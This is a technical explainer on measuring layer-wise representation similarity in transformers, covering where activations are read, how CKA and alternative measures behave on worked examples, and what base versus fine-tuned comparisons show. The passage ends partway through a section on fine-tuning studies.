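# How to interpret layer-wise representation similarity in transformer networks

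## What is being compared when two transformer layers are compared?

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of identically designed layers. Almost all large language models are transformers. At each layer, the network represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. To compare layers, researchers run the same inputs through one or two models, record these vectors at chosen layers, and compute a score for how similar two sets of vectors are. The usual score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1. Researchers use these scores to find where in a network the processing changes, to see how much additional training has changed a model, and to guess which layers they could remove.

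Before computing a similarity score, a researcher chooses where inside the layer to record activations, which tokens to keep, and which inputs to run. Two papers that report the similarity of "layer 20 and layer 21" can therefore be based on quite different measurements.

### One token's path through a layer

The model starts by looking up an embedding for the token, a vector $h_0$ of $d$ numbers. Each layer then takes the token's current vector and adds something to it:

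$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

The bare $h_{l-1}$ on the right is the skip connection: the old vector bypasses the layer's computation and arrives unchanged on the other side. The term $f_l(h_{l-1})$ is the layer update, everything that layer $l$ contributes. Two modules produce it, one after the other:

$$a_l = \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1})), \qquad m_l = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1} + a_l)), \qquad h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

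The attention module moves information between tokens, so its update also depends on the other tokens' vectors, although the notation doesn't show this. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for the running sum $h_l$. After layer 20, the stream is the sum of the embedding, twenty attention outputs and twenty MLP outputs. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

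The remaining piece is Norm, the normalisation layer, which brings each token's vector to a standard size before a module uses it. There are two common versions. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

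Here $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, $\gamma$ is a learned gain with one number per coordinate, $\beta$ is a learned shift, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed the second version as a substitute for the first that requires less computation. The two agree exactly when the mean is zero. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use the second version, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

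For $x = (4, 2, 0, -2)$, with all gains at 1 and no shift, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 1 and divides by 2.24, which gives about $(1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34)$. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. It divides by 2.45, which gives about $(1.63, 0.82, 0, -0.82)$. Multiplying $x$ by ten changes neither output, so the downstream module never receives the vector's original length.

The arrangement above, with Norm in front of each module, goes by the name "pre-norm", and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes it as the current standard. A pre-norm model applies one more normalisation after the last layer, just before it predicts. The original transformer and BERT, an influential text encoder from Google, use the "post-norm" order, as Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out step by step. So does RoBERTa, BERT's close successor.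 There the normalisation comes after the addition:

$$h' = \text{Norm}(h_{l-1} + \text{Attn}(h_{l-1})), \qquad h_l = \text{Norm}(h' + \text{MLP}(h'))$$

Post-norm models still have skip connections, but they rescale the running sum twice per layer, so $h_l$ is no longer a plain sum of what came before. Some recent models, including Gemma 2, normalise the input and output of each module but not the running sum. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared all three designs in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. The variance of the hidden vectors stayed roughly constant with depth under post-norm, grew about linearly when both input and output were normalised, and grew exponentially under pre-norm. A finding about layer similarity in BERT, a post-norm model, therefore may not carry over to Llama, a pre-norm model.

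### Where to read the activations

A researcher can record a token's vector at several points along this path.

| Place | In a pre-norm model | What a comparison there is about |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | $h_l$ | Everything the model has accumulated for the token up to layer $l$ |
| Normalised input | $\text{Norm}(h_{l-1})$ | What the attention module of layer $l$ receives |
| Module output | $a_l$ or $m_l$ | What one module contributes |
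| Layer update | $h_l - h_{l-1} = a_l + m_l$ | What the layer as a whole contributes |

Residual streams are the right thing to compare when testing whether the same information is available at layer 20 after fine-tuning. They are a poor choice for testing whether layer 20 itself now does something different, because the stream also contains the embedding and nineteen earlier updates, which can keep the similarity score high on their own. The layer's update is a better measure for this, but an imperfect one, since a layer with unchanged weights will produce a different update if earlier layers give it a different input. In a post-norm model, the difference $h_l - h_{l-1}$ also includes the effect of rescaling, so it no longer equals the sum of the module outputs.

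The normalised input differs from the stream in ways that can change CKA. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that one can fold LayerNorm's mean subtraction, gain and shift into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division by each token's own standard deviation can't be folded in this way, because the divisor differs from token to token. CKA is unaffected by a scaling factor common to all tokens, but a separate factor for each token can change it. The gain can change it too, because it stretches some coordinates more than others.

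Papers differ in which parts of a layer they compare and in what they call them. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) uses "activations" for the attention and MLP outputs. It compares each module's outputs at successive points in training with its outputs at the end, for the Pythia family of language models. By 20% of training, the average CKA in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention; in the two smallest models it was around 0.5. Module outputs suit the study of when each part of the network settles into its final function. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) records eleven places in every layer, including the normalised inputs, the intermediate projections inside attention and the MLP, and the outputs of both modules. It does not record the raw residual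 stream, so its similarity maps represent something different from a map of residual streams in the same model.

### From inputs to an activation matrix

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ texts through a model and keeps one vector of $d$ numbers per text from a chosen place in the model. Stacking the vectors as rows gives an $n \times d$ activation matrix, which is how *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation. Each row represents an input and each column a coordinate. A similarity measure takes two such matrices and returns a number. Both matrices must hold the same inputs in the same order, but their widths can differ, at least for CKA, which compares how the inputs relate to one another within each matrix.

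But a text has many tokens, and the model holds a vector for each. Something has to turn them into rows.

BERT-style encoders put a special classification token, CLS, in front of every input, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, feed its final vector to the classifier as a summary of the whole text. This makes CLS the natural row to keep for a fine-tuned classifier, but a questionable one for the base model. Devlin and colleagues note that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, since pretraining used it only to predict whether one sentence follows another. Comparing CLS vectors before and after fine-tuning therefore compares vectors trained for different purposes. It also ignores the other tokens, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that these and the intermediate layers hold useful information that the CLS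 vector discards.

In GPT-style models, which predict text from left to right, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The last token is therefore the only one that can reflect the whole input, and the model predicts the next token from its final vector. But that vector may reflect the end of the text more than its content, for instance if every prompt ends with a question mark. Using the first token's vector, as with CLS, would be a mistake in these models because the first token can attend only to itself. If every input opens with the same start token, that vector is identical for all $n$ inputs and there is no variation to compare.

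Averaging over all tokens gives one row per text and uses the whole input, but it blurs differences between positions, and a single token with enormous values can dominate the mean. The other option is to skip pooling and treat every token as a row. Lee and colleagues do this with all non-padding tokens, so 87 mathematics problems yield thousands of rows. The comparison then measures whether two layers arrange *tokens* alike rather than *texts*, and part of the agreement may come simply from both layers placing all the commas together. The rows also have to match up, which is easy for a base model and its fine-tuned version but fails when two models split text into tokens differently.

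### Reading a heat map

A within-model comparison scores the layers of one model against each other, while a cross-model comparison scores them against the layers of another model. Researchers usually show either kind as a grid in which the colour of the cell at row $i$, column $j$ shows the similarity of layer $i$ and layer $j$.

In a within-model grid the diagonal is always 1, because it compares each layer with itself, and the two halves mirror each other. Neither holds in a cross-model grid. Here is one with invented numbers, for a four-layer base model and its fine-tuned version:

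| | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 | Base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Tuned 2 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Tuned 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Tuned 4 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Scores on the diagonal, which compare layers at equal depth, fall from 0.99 to 0.35. The other scores compare layers at different depths. Tuned layer 3 scores about 0.6 against every base layer, so it has no close counterpart in the base model. If fine-tuning had only delayed some processing by a layer, tuned layer 3 would score high against base layer 2.

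Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, present four grids of similarity scores for ALBERT, a relative of BERT, before and after fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence implies another. The grid comparing the original model with itself has a bright band along the diagonal that fades with distance, the usual sign of gradual change. In the grid comparing the fine-tuned model with itself, the first ten or so layers form one bright square and the last fourteen form another, with low scores between them. Of the other two grids, one compares the fine-tuned model with the original, and the other compares two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random restart. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so the two squares show that layers with identical weights can hold very different representations.

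Colours can be misleading when grids use different scales. Phang and colleagues use one colour scale for all four grids, so they can be compared by eye. Lee and colleagues plot *changes* in CKA during training on a scale that stops at plus or minus 0.06, so their most vivid cells may represent a shift too small to see on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Fine-tuning, and two senses of "similar"

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has pretrained weights. Devlin and colleagues add one small output layer for the task, then update every parameter on labelled examples. Developers also fine-tune base models to follow instructions or reason at length.

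LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. An adapted part of the network computes $Wx + BAx$ instead of $Wx$, where $A$ maps $x$ to a short vector of $r$ numbers and $B$ expands it again. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. Representations can still change when the original weights are frozen, because the added term alters the layer's update and so the input of every later layer. Layers *before* the first adapted one compute exactly what they did in the base model, so comparing them with their base-model counterparts gives a similarity of 1 by construction.

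All the scores so far measure representational similarity, which is how alike internal activations are. Functional similarity is how closely models agree in their outputs, or in what later layers can do with a representation. A simple functional measure is the share of inputs on which two classifiers choose the same label. Representational and functional measures are not interchangeable. Most representational measures ignore column order because the numbering of coordinates inside a network is arbitrary, but output columns have fixed meanings. Klabunde and colleagues observe that such a measure, applied to outputs, would treat two models as equivalent even when they give 100% probability to different classes. For example, a classifier that swapped the labels "cat" and "dog" would get a perfect similarity score when compared with a correct one.

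Suppose that layer 20 of a base model and layer 20 of its fine-tuned version have a similarity score of 0.98. The score shows only that, at the chosen place and with the chosen tokens, the two layers arrange these particular inputs in nearly the same way. A practitioner will want to conclude that fine-tuning left layer 20 unchanged, and perhaps freeze it in the next training run or look elsewhere for the source of the new behaviour. Whether 0.98 justifies that conclusion depends on what two layers with little in common would have scored on the same inputs, and on how much a model's behaviour can change while the score stays that high.

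## What does CKA compute, and how do other measures differ?

CKA measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each of two layers, then compares the two sets of similarities. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks, and the version that paper mostly used, linear CKA, is still the usual one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) notes that its formula is the same as that of the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976.

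### Building the score

CKA compares two activation matrices, $X$ with $p$ columns and $Y$ with $q$ columns, whose rows correspond to the same $n$ inputs. It first centres each matrix by subtracting each column's mean, which removes any vector that all the inputs share.

CKA next computes a Gram matrix for each layer, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Both are $n \times n$, whatever the layers' widths. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$, which is positive when both lie on the same side of the average input and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

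Then multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry and add everything up. Up to a constant, the result is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\text{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix $H$ does the centring. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ already have mean zero, $H$ changes nothing and the trace is simply $\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}$. HSIC grows when the activations grow, so the last step divides by each matrix's HSIC with itself:

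$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\,\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

*SOTAlign* (2026) proves that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices when each is written as a list of $n^2$ numbers.

A second form of the same quantity is often easier to compute and to interpret. For centred matrices, $\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Therefore

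$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is the covariance between one coordinate of $Y$ and one coordinate of $X$, up to a constant factor, so comparing all pairs of inputs gives the same number as comparing all pairs of coordinates.

With one coordinate per layer, the formula reduces to something familiar. Let three inputs have the values $x = (-1, 0, 1)$ in one layer and $y = (-2, 1, 1)$ in the other. Both already have mean zero. The Gram matrices are

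$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives $4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9$. The lengths of the two lists are 2 and 6, so CKA is $9/(2 \times 6) = 0.75$. The ordinary correlation between $x$ and $y$ is $3/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.87$, and its square is also 0.75, because linear CKA in one dimension is the squared correlation.

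Like correlation, linear CKA can also miss curved relationships. The squares of $x$ are $(1, 0, 1)$, and their linear CKA with $x$ is 0, although $x$ determines them completely. Kernel CKA can detect such relationships. It replaces the inner product with another function of two vectors, usually the Gaussian $\exp(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, also known as the RBF kernel. A small $\sigma$ gives weight mainly to pairs of inputs that lie close together. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear and RBF kernels in most of their experiments.

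The name "CKA" therefore covers several computations. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined the code for five papers and used 12 names to distinguish the versions they found. The versions differ in the kernel, in how they estimate HSIC from a finite sample, and in whether they return the score itself or, for example, its arccosine. On the same two datasets, they gave widely varying values, and no simple conversion turned one into another.

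### Large-variance directions dominate

Now give each layer two features. In the first layer they are uncorrelated, with variances 9 and 1. The second layer keeps the large feature and replaces the small one with an unrelated feature of the same variance. Four inputs are enough to build this case:

| Input | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| B | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
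| C | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| D | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The covariance between the layers is 9 for the large feature and 0 everywhere else, so the numerator is $9^2 = 81$. The squared variances within each layer add up to $81 + 1 = 82$, so the denominator is $\sqrt{82} \cdot \sqrt{82} = 82$. CKA is therefore $81/82$, or about 0.99, even though half the features are new.

Kornblith and colleagues give the general rule. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th principal direction of $K$ and $\lambda_X^i$ the variance along it (up to a constant), and likewise for $L$. Then

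$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

CKA weights each match between a direction in one layer and a direction in the other by the product of their variances. If a shared direction has nine times the variance of another shared direction in both layers, it counts 81 times as much.

In a wide layer, this weighting can keep CKA high even when most of the variance has changed. Suppose a layer has one feature of variance 100 and a thousand uncorrelated features of variance 1, and a second layer keeps the first feature but replaces the others with new uncorrelated features of variance 1. The new features carry 1,000 of the 1,100 units of variance, or 91%, but CKA between the two layers is still $100^2/(100^2 + 1000) \approx 0.91$.

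Trained networks show the same concentration. When Kornblith and colleagues compared image classifiers from different training runs, the Gram matrices agreed only along their largest directions. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 coordinates, they agreed along roughly 10, the number of image classes. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, smallest first. They measured how many they had to delete before the layer differed from the original by more than the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components. With Procrustes and PWCCA, two measures defined below that weight variance less strongly, they had to delete about 85% and 55%.

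This weighting is a fault if the low-variance directions affect how the model functions, and geometry alone cannot show whether they do.

### What CKA ignores, and why

Rotating or reflecting all the vectors of a layer leaves CKA unchanged, because an orthogonal matrix $Q$ gives $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = K$. Reordering the coordinates is a special case. Multiplying the whole layer by one number also has no effect, because the number cancels in the normalisation. Centring removes any vector added to every input's representation.

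Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA. If we multiply the small feature in the first layer of the four-input example by nine, CKA between the original and stretched versions is $9/41$, or about 0.22. A linear map could undo this change exactly, yet it lowers the score by 0.78, whereas replacing the small feature altogether lowered it by only 0.01. Duplicating a feature can have the same effect, since 81 copies of it change the Gram matrix exactly as multiplying it by nine does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling and duplication among the reasons two layers with equivalent content can have a low CKA.

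Rescaling a layer's output for a single input can also change CKA, even when the layer has only one coordinate. If such a layer maps three inputs to $x = (-1, 0, 1)$, multiplying only the third value by four lowers CKA with the original to 0.89.

Kornblith and colleagues chose these properties in opposition to an earlier argument that similarity measures should ignore every invertible linear map. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, so if an invertible map $A$ transforms the activations, changing the weights to $A^{-1}W$ restores the same output. On that argument, a similarity score should not depend on $A$.

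*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* gives two reasons against using a similarity score that stays the same under every invertible linear map. First, such a score breaks down when a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. An invertible linear map can then carry any set of linearly independent vectors onto any other, so all full-rank representations receive the same score. The score would be useless for a language model with 4,096 coordinates per layer and a sample of 1,000 texts. Second, the score ignores scale, which is part of what trained networks have in common. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along directions of large variance, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. A measure that ignores scale gives agreement in these directions no more weight than agreement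 in the smallest ones. A measure that ignored only rotations and separate rescalings of the coordinates would have the same problems, because every invertible linear map is a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation in succession.

Ignoring rotation makes the most sense when comparing networks from separate training runs, because coordinate 17 in one has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other. A fine-tuned model, however, starts with the same coordinates as its base model. If fine-tuning rotated the residual stream at layer 20, CKA between the two models at that layer would be 1, but later layers with unchanged weights would receive quite different inputs.

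### Matching layers across training runs

To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. They reasoned that a good measure should pick the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, reached 45.4%. The three measures based on canonical correlation, CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA, scored between 1.4% and 15.1%. Most of these scores were close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing among about ten layers.

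This result did much to recommend CKA, but it comes from convolutional image networks. The same paper's appendix repeats the test on ten transformer encoders for English-to-German translation, each with 12 sublayers (attention modules and MLPs, counted separately), using 75,804 tokens. There linear CKA has no general lead:

| Measure | After normalisation | After the gain | Module output | After the skip connection |
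|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA ($\sigma$ = 0.4 × median distance) | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |

CCA may have recovered because there are far more tokens (tens of thousands) than coordinates. The first two columns differ as the theory predicts. CCA ignores stretching, so it gives identical results before and after the gain, while linear CKA improves by 17 points. The last column is the relevant one for comparing residual streams, and linear CKA does worst of the four there.

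The test also checks only whether the matching layer scores highest. A measure can pass by scoring the matching layer 0.99 and all the others 0.98, so passing does not show how different two layers with a CKA of 0.98 are.

### Other measures

The table below gives each measure's score for the four-input example, in which the second layer replaces the small feature. "Shift" means adding one fixed vector to every input.

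| Measure | Procedure | Changes it ignores | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Cosine between centred Gram matrices | Rotation, uniform scaling, shift | Changes in low-variance directions | 0.99 |
| CCA | Average correlation between best-matched directions | Any invertible linear map, shift | How variance is distributed; all differences if inputs are too few | 0.50 |
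| SVCCA | CCA after dropping the smallest principal components | Rotation, uniform scaling, shift | Anything in the dropped components | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | CCA with weights from the first layer | Uniform scaling, shift | How variance is distributed in the second layer | 0.75 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Distance remaining after the best rotation | Rotation; also uniform scaling and shift if normalised and centred | Changes in low-variance directions, though less than CKA | 0.90 |
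| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | Correlation between the rankings of all pairwise distances | Rotation, uniform scaling, shift, order-preserving distortion of distances | The sizes of distances | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity | Average cosine between an input's two vectors | Rescaling of single inputs | Changes of length; most changes if all vectors share a large component | 0.90 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Share of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that both layers have in common | Anything that preserves the neighbour sets | The arrangement of distant groups | 1.00 ($k$ = 1), 0.50 ($k$ = 2) |

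Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots, \rho_p$ (with $p \le q$), and the score is their mean or the mean of their squares. In the example, $\rho_1 = 1$ for the large feature and $\rho_2 = 0$ for the small one. CCA counts both equally, so a coordinate of pure noise can affect the score as much as the feature the model's answer depends on.

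SVCCA and PWCCA are two attempts to fix this. Singular vector CCA first reduces each layer to its largest principal components, usually enough to keep 99% of the variance, then averages the CCA correlations between the reduced layers. The score depends on the cutoff. Keeping 90% of the variance in the example would drop the small feature and raise the score from 0.5 to 1. Projection-weighted CCA keeps every direction but weights $\rho_i$ by $\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$, where $x_j$ is a column of $X$ and $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found in $X$. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two layers can change the result. They also depend on individual columns, so rotating $X$ can change it too. Ding and colleagues found that changing the random seed can affect PWCCA more than changing the layer. In two BERT models that differed only in seed, the PWCCA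 distance between the two seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer of one model and any other layer of that model.

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of vectors onto the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. CKA's numerator sums the *squares* of the same singular values, so it favours large directions more. If both matrices are centred and scaled to unit norm, $\|X^\top Y\|_*$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, which is the figure in the table. Rotating one layer onto another requires equal widths, so *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) projects both onto the same number of dimensions. Klabunde and colleagues note that the right-hand side of the formula also works for unequal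 widths.

In the example, four of these measures differ in how much weight they give to a direction's size. CCA gives both features a weight of 1, for a score of $1/2$. PWCCA weights them by standard deviation, for $3/4$. Procrustes weights them by variance, for $9/10$, and CKA by squared variance, for $81/82$. In the layer with a thousand replaced features, CKA is 0.91, but Procrustes similarity is $100/1100$, or 0.09. *Contravariance Theory* argues that a high CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity. That holds as CKA approaches 1, but how close to 1 it must be depends on how unevenly the variance is spread.

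Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings. For each of two layers, it lists the distance between every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists. Researchers usually use Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. As *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out, this means only the order of the distances counts. The score in the example is as low as 0.5 because the four longest distances swap places in the ranking, though most distances hardly change. RSA originally defined the distance between two inputs as one minus the correlation of their vectors across coordinates. Klabunde and colleagues' overview marks this version as sensitive to rotation, unlike the version that uses Euclidean distances.

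RSA becomes linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres them by row and by column, and compares them with a cosine instead of a rank correlation. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, describe the same link for a measure that subtracts the centred Gram matrices instead of taking the cosine between them. The square of their distance can be estimated without bias, which they prove is impossible for CKA, but the distance also grows when one layer is a scaled-up copy of the other.

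Cosine similarity is the simplest of these measures and the only one that gives a meaningful score for a single input. It is the cosine of the angle between an input's vectors in the two layers, averaged over inputs. This makes sense only if the coordinates correspond, as they do along one model's residual stream or between a base model and its fine-tuned version. For unrelated models, some researchers apply the Procrustes rotation first. The plain version does not centre the data, so a component that all inputs share can hide everything else. Adding 30 to the second coordinate of every vector in the four-input example raises the average cosine from 0.9 to above 0.999, while CKA stays at $81/82$.

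Nearest-neighbour overlap compares only each input's closest neighbours. For each input, it finds the $k$ nearest inputs in each layer and computes what fraction the two sets share. Some papers divide the number of shared neighbours by $k$, and others, including *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), divide it by the size of the sets' union. If two layers share five of ten neighbours, the first convention gives 0.5 and the second 0.33. The score also depends on $k$. In the example, each input keeps its nearest neighbour but changes its second-nearest, so the score under the first convention is 1 for $k = 1$ and 0.5 for $k = 2$.

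### When the order of distances agrees but CKA does not

Two layers can agree about which inputs are closer together and still differ in how much closer they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a paper from October 2026, work out what this does to each measure. They start from vectors of length 1 and transform every squared distance $D$ in the same way:

$$D' = 2\left(1 - e^{-\beta D/2}\right)$$

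The function always increases, so a larger distance stays larger. Every input keeps its nearest neighbours for every $k$, and neighbour overlap is exactly 1. RSA with rank correlation is also 1. But as $\beta$ grows, the distances bunch up just below 2, until all inputs are almost equally far apart. CKA with the original then falls towards

$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{n-1}}, \qquad r = \frac{(\text{tr}\,\bar{K})^2}{\|\bar{K}\|_F^2}$$

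where $\bar{K}$ is the centred Gram matrix of the original layer and $r$ is its effective number of dimensions. With 1,001 inputs that vary along 10 equally strong directions, the limit is 0.1.

Real pairs of layers differ both by a distortion of this kind and by disagreements about particular pairs of inputs. When both effects are small, Shi and colleagues show that the loss of CKA is roughly the sum of two terms:

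$$1 - \text{CKA} \approx \big(1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{distortion}}\big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

Here $\text{CKA}_{\text{distortion}}$ is the score that the distortion alone would produce, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the remaining disagreements, and $\varsigma^2$ measures the spread of the distances. We cannot separate the two terms from a single CKA value. Neighbour overlap responds only to disagreements that move an input into or out of another input's set of $k$ nearest neighbours. With $k$ fixed, these neighbours are closer together in a larger sample, so the same two models can have a lower overlap.

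Such distortions can arise from training in an idealised model of contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching items together. Shi and colleagues show that two learners with different contrastive objectives produce distances in the same order, but the distances differ by exactly this kind of function. With enough data, their neighbour sets agree reliably, while CKA settles below 1. Several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that fell outside its assumptions, so experiments are still needed to determine how much of a typical drop in CKA comes from distortion.

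Computing both CKA and neighbour overlap helps to narrow down how two representations differ. Low CKA with high neighbour overlap suggests that the sizes of distances have changed, for example because groups of inputs moved apart while their members stayed together. High CKA with low overlap suggests changes in low-variance directions, which can alter which inputs are closest to each other while barely affecting CKA.

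## What do comparisons of base and fine-tuned models show?

Fine-tuning usually changes a transformer's late layers most, at least as measured by CKA and similar scores. Studies since 2021 have found this in text classifiers, translation models and instruction-tuned language models, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The size of the change varies widely, with last-layer CKA between the base and fine-tuned models ranging from 0.94 in one study to as low as 0.15 in another. Part of that variation comes from the choice of tokens and inputs. Several mechanisms could produce this pattern, so the scores alone do not support the conclusion, drawn in many of the papers, that the late layers hold the new task and the early ones hold general knowledge.

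### Encoders fine-tuned as classifiers

The ALBERT grids described earlier come from one of the first detailed studies of this question. Phang and colleagues fine-tuned three BERT-style encoders (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve language tasks, such as detecting paraphrases and judging whether a review is positive. They computed CKA between layers using the CLS vectors of each task's validation examples.

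Nearly every fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model showed the same two clusters of early and late layers as those grids, which the paper calls a block-diagonal pattern. The early layers still resembled those of the original model, but the late layers were largely unlike any original layer, so fine-tuning had not just moved an existing representation to a different layer. Two fine-tuning runs on the same task still produced similar late layers, probably because both started from the same pretrained weights.

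If the last few layers of a classifier hold nearly the same CLS vector, the output layer should work on any of them. Phang and colleagues tested this by removing the top layers and feeding the output layer the vector from an intermediate layer, with no further training. Without the top four of its twelve layers, RoBERTa still scored 95.5 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.1 for the full model. ALBERT could lose an even larger fraction of its layers. But a new output layer trained on intermediate vectors from the original model, before fine-tuning, performed very poorly. So the classifier needed the changes that fine-tuning had made, but not all the layers in which CKA detected them. Layer 12 can differ greatly from its original version just because it passes on what layer 8 computed.

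ELECTRA was the exception. Its late layers mostly stayed dissimilar, and discarding even one or two hurt performance quickly. Phang and colleagues suspect that its pretraining task is the reason. ELECTRA learns to detect words that another model has replaced, whereas RoBERTa and ALBERT learn to fill in missing words.

Pretraining had not fitted the CLS vector to any of the twelve tasks, so fine-tuning was likely to change it a lot. This weakens the evidence from the low scores against the original model, but not the evidence from the discarding test.

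### More architectures and training objectives

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, extended the comparison to 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including GPT-style transformers and two recurrent models, Mamba and RWKV. The fine-tuning objectives ranged from continuing the original pretraining task to contrastive learning of sentence vectors. Billa averaged the activations over all tokens of each of 290 short mathematical and relational texts, and measured the change from the base model at seven depths with both $1 - \text{CKA}$ and Procrustes distance. The slope of a line fitted to the seven values, which Billa calls the locality gradient, is positive if the change grows towards the output.

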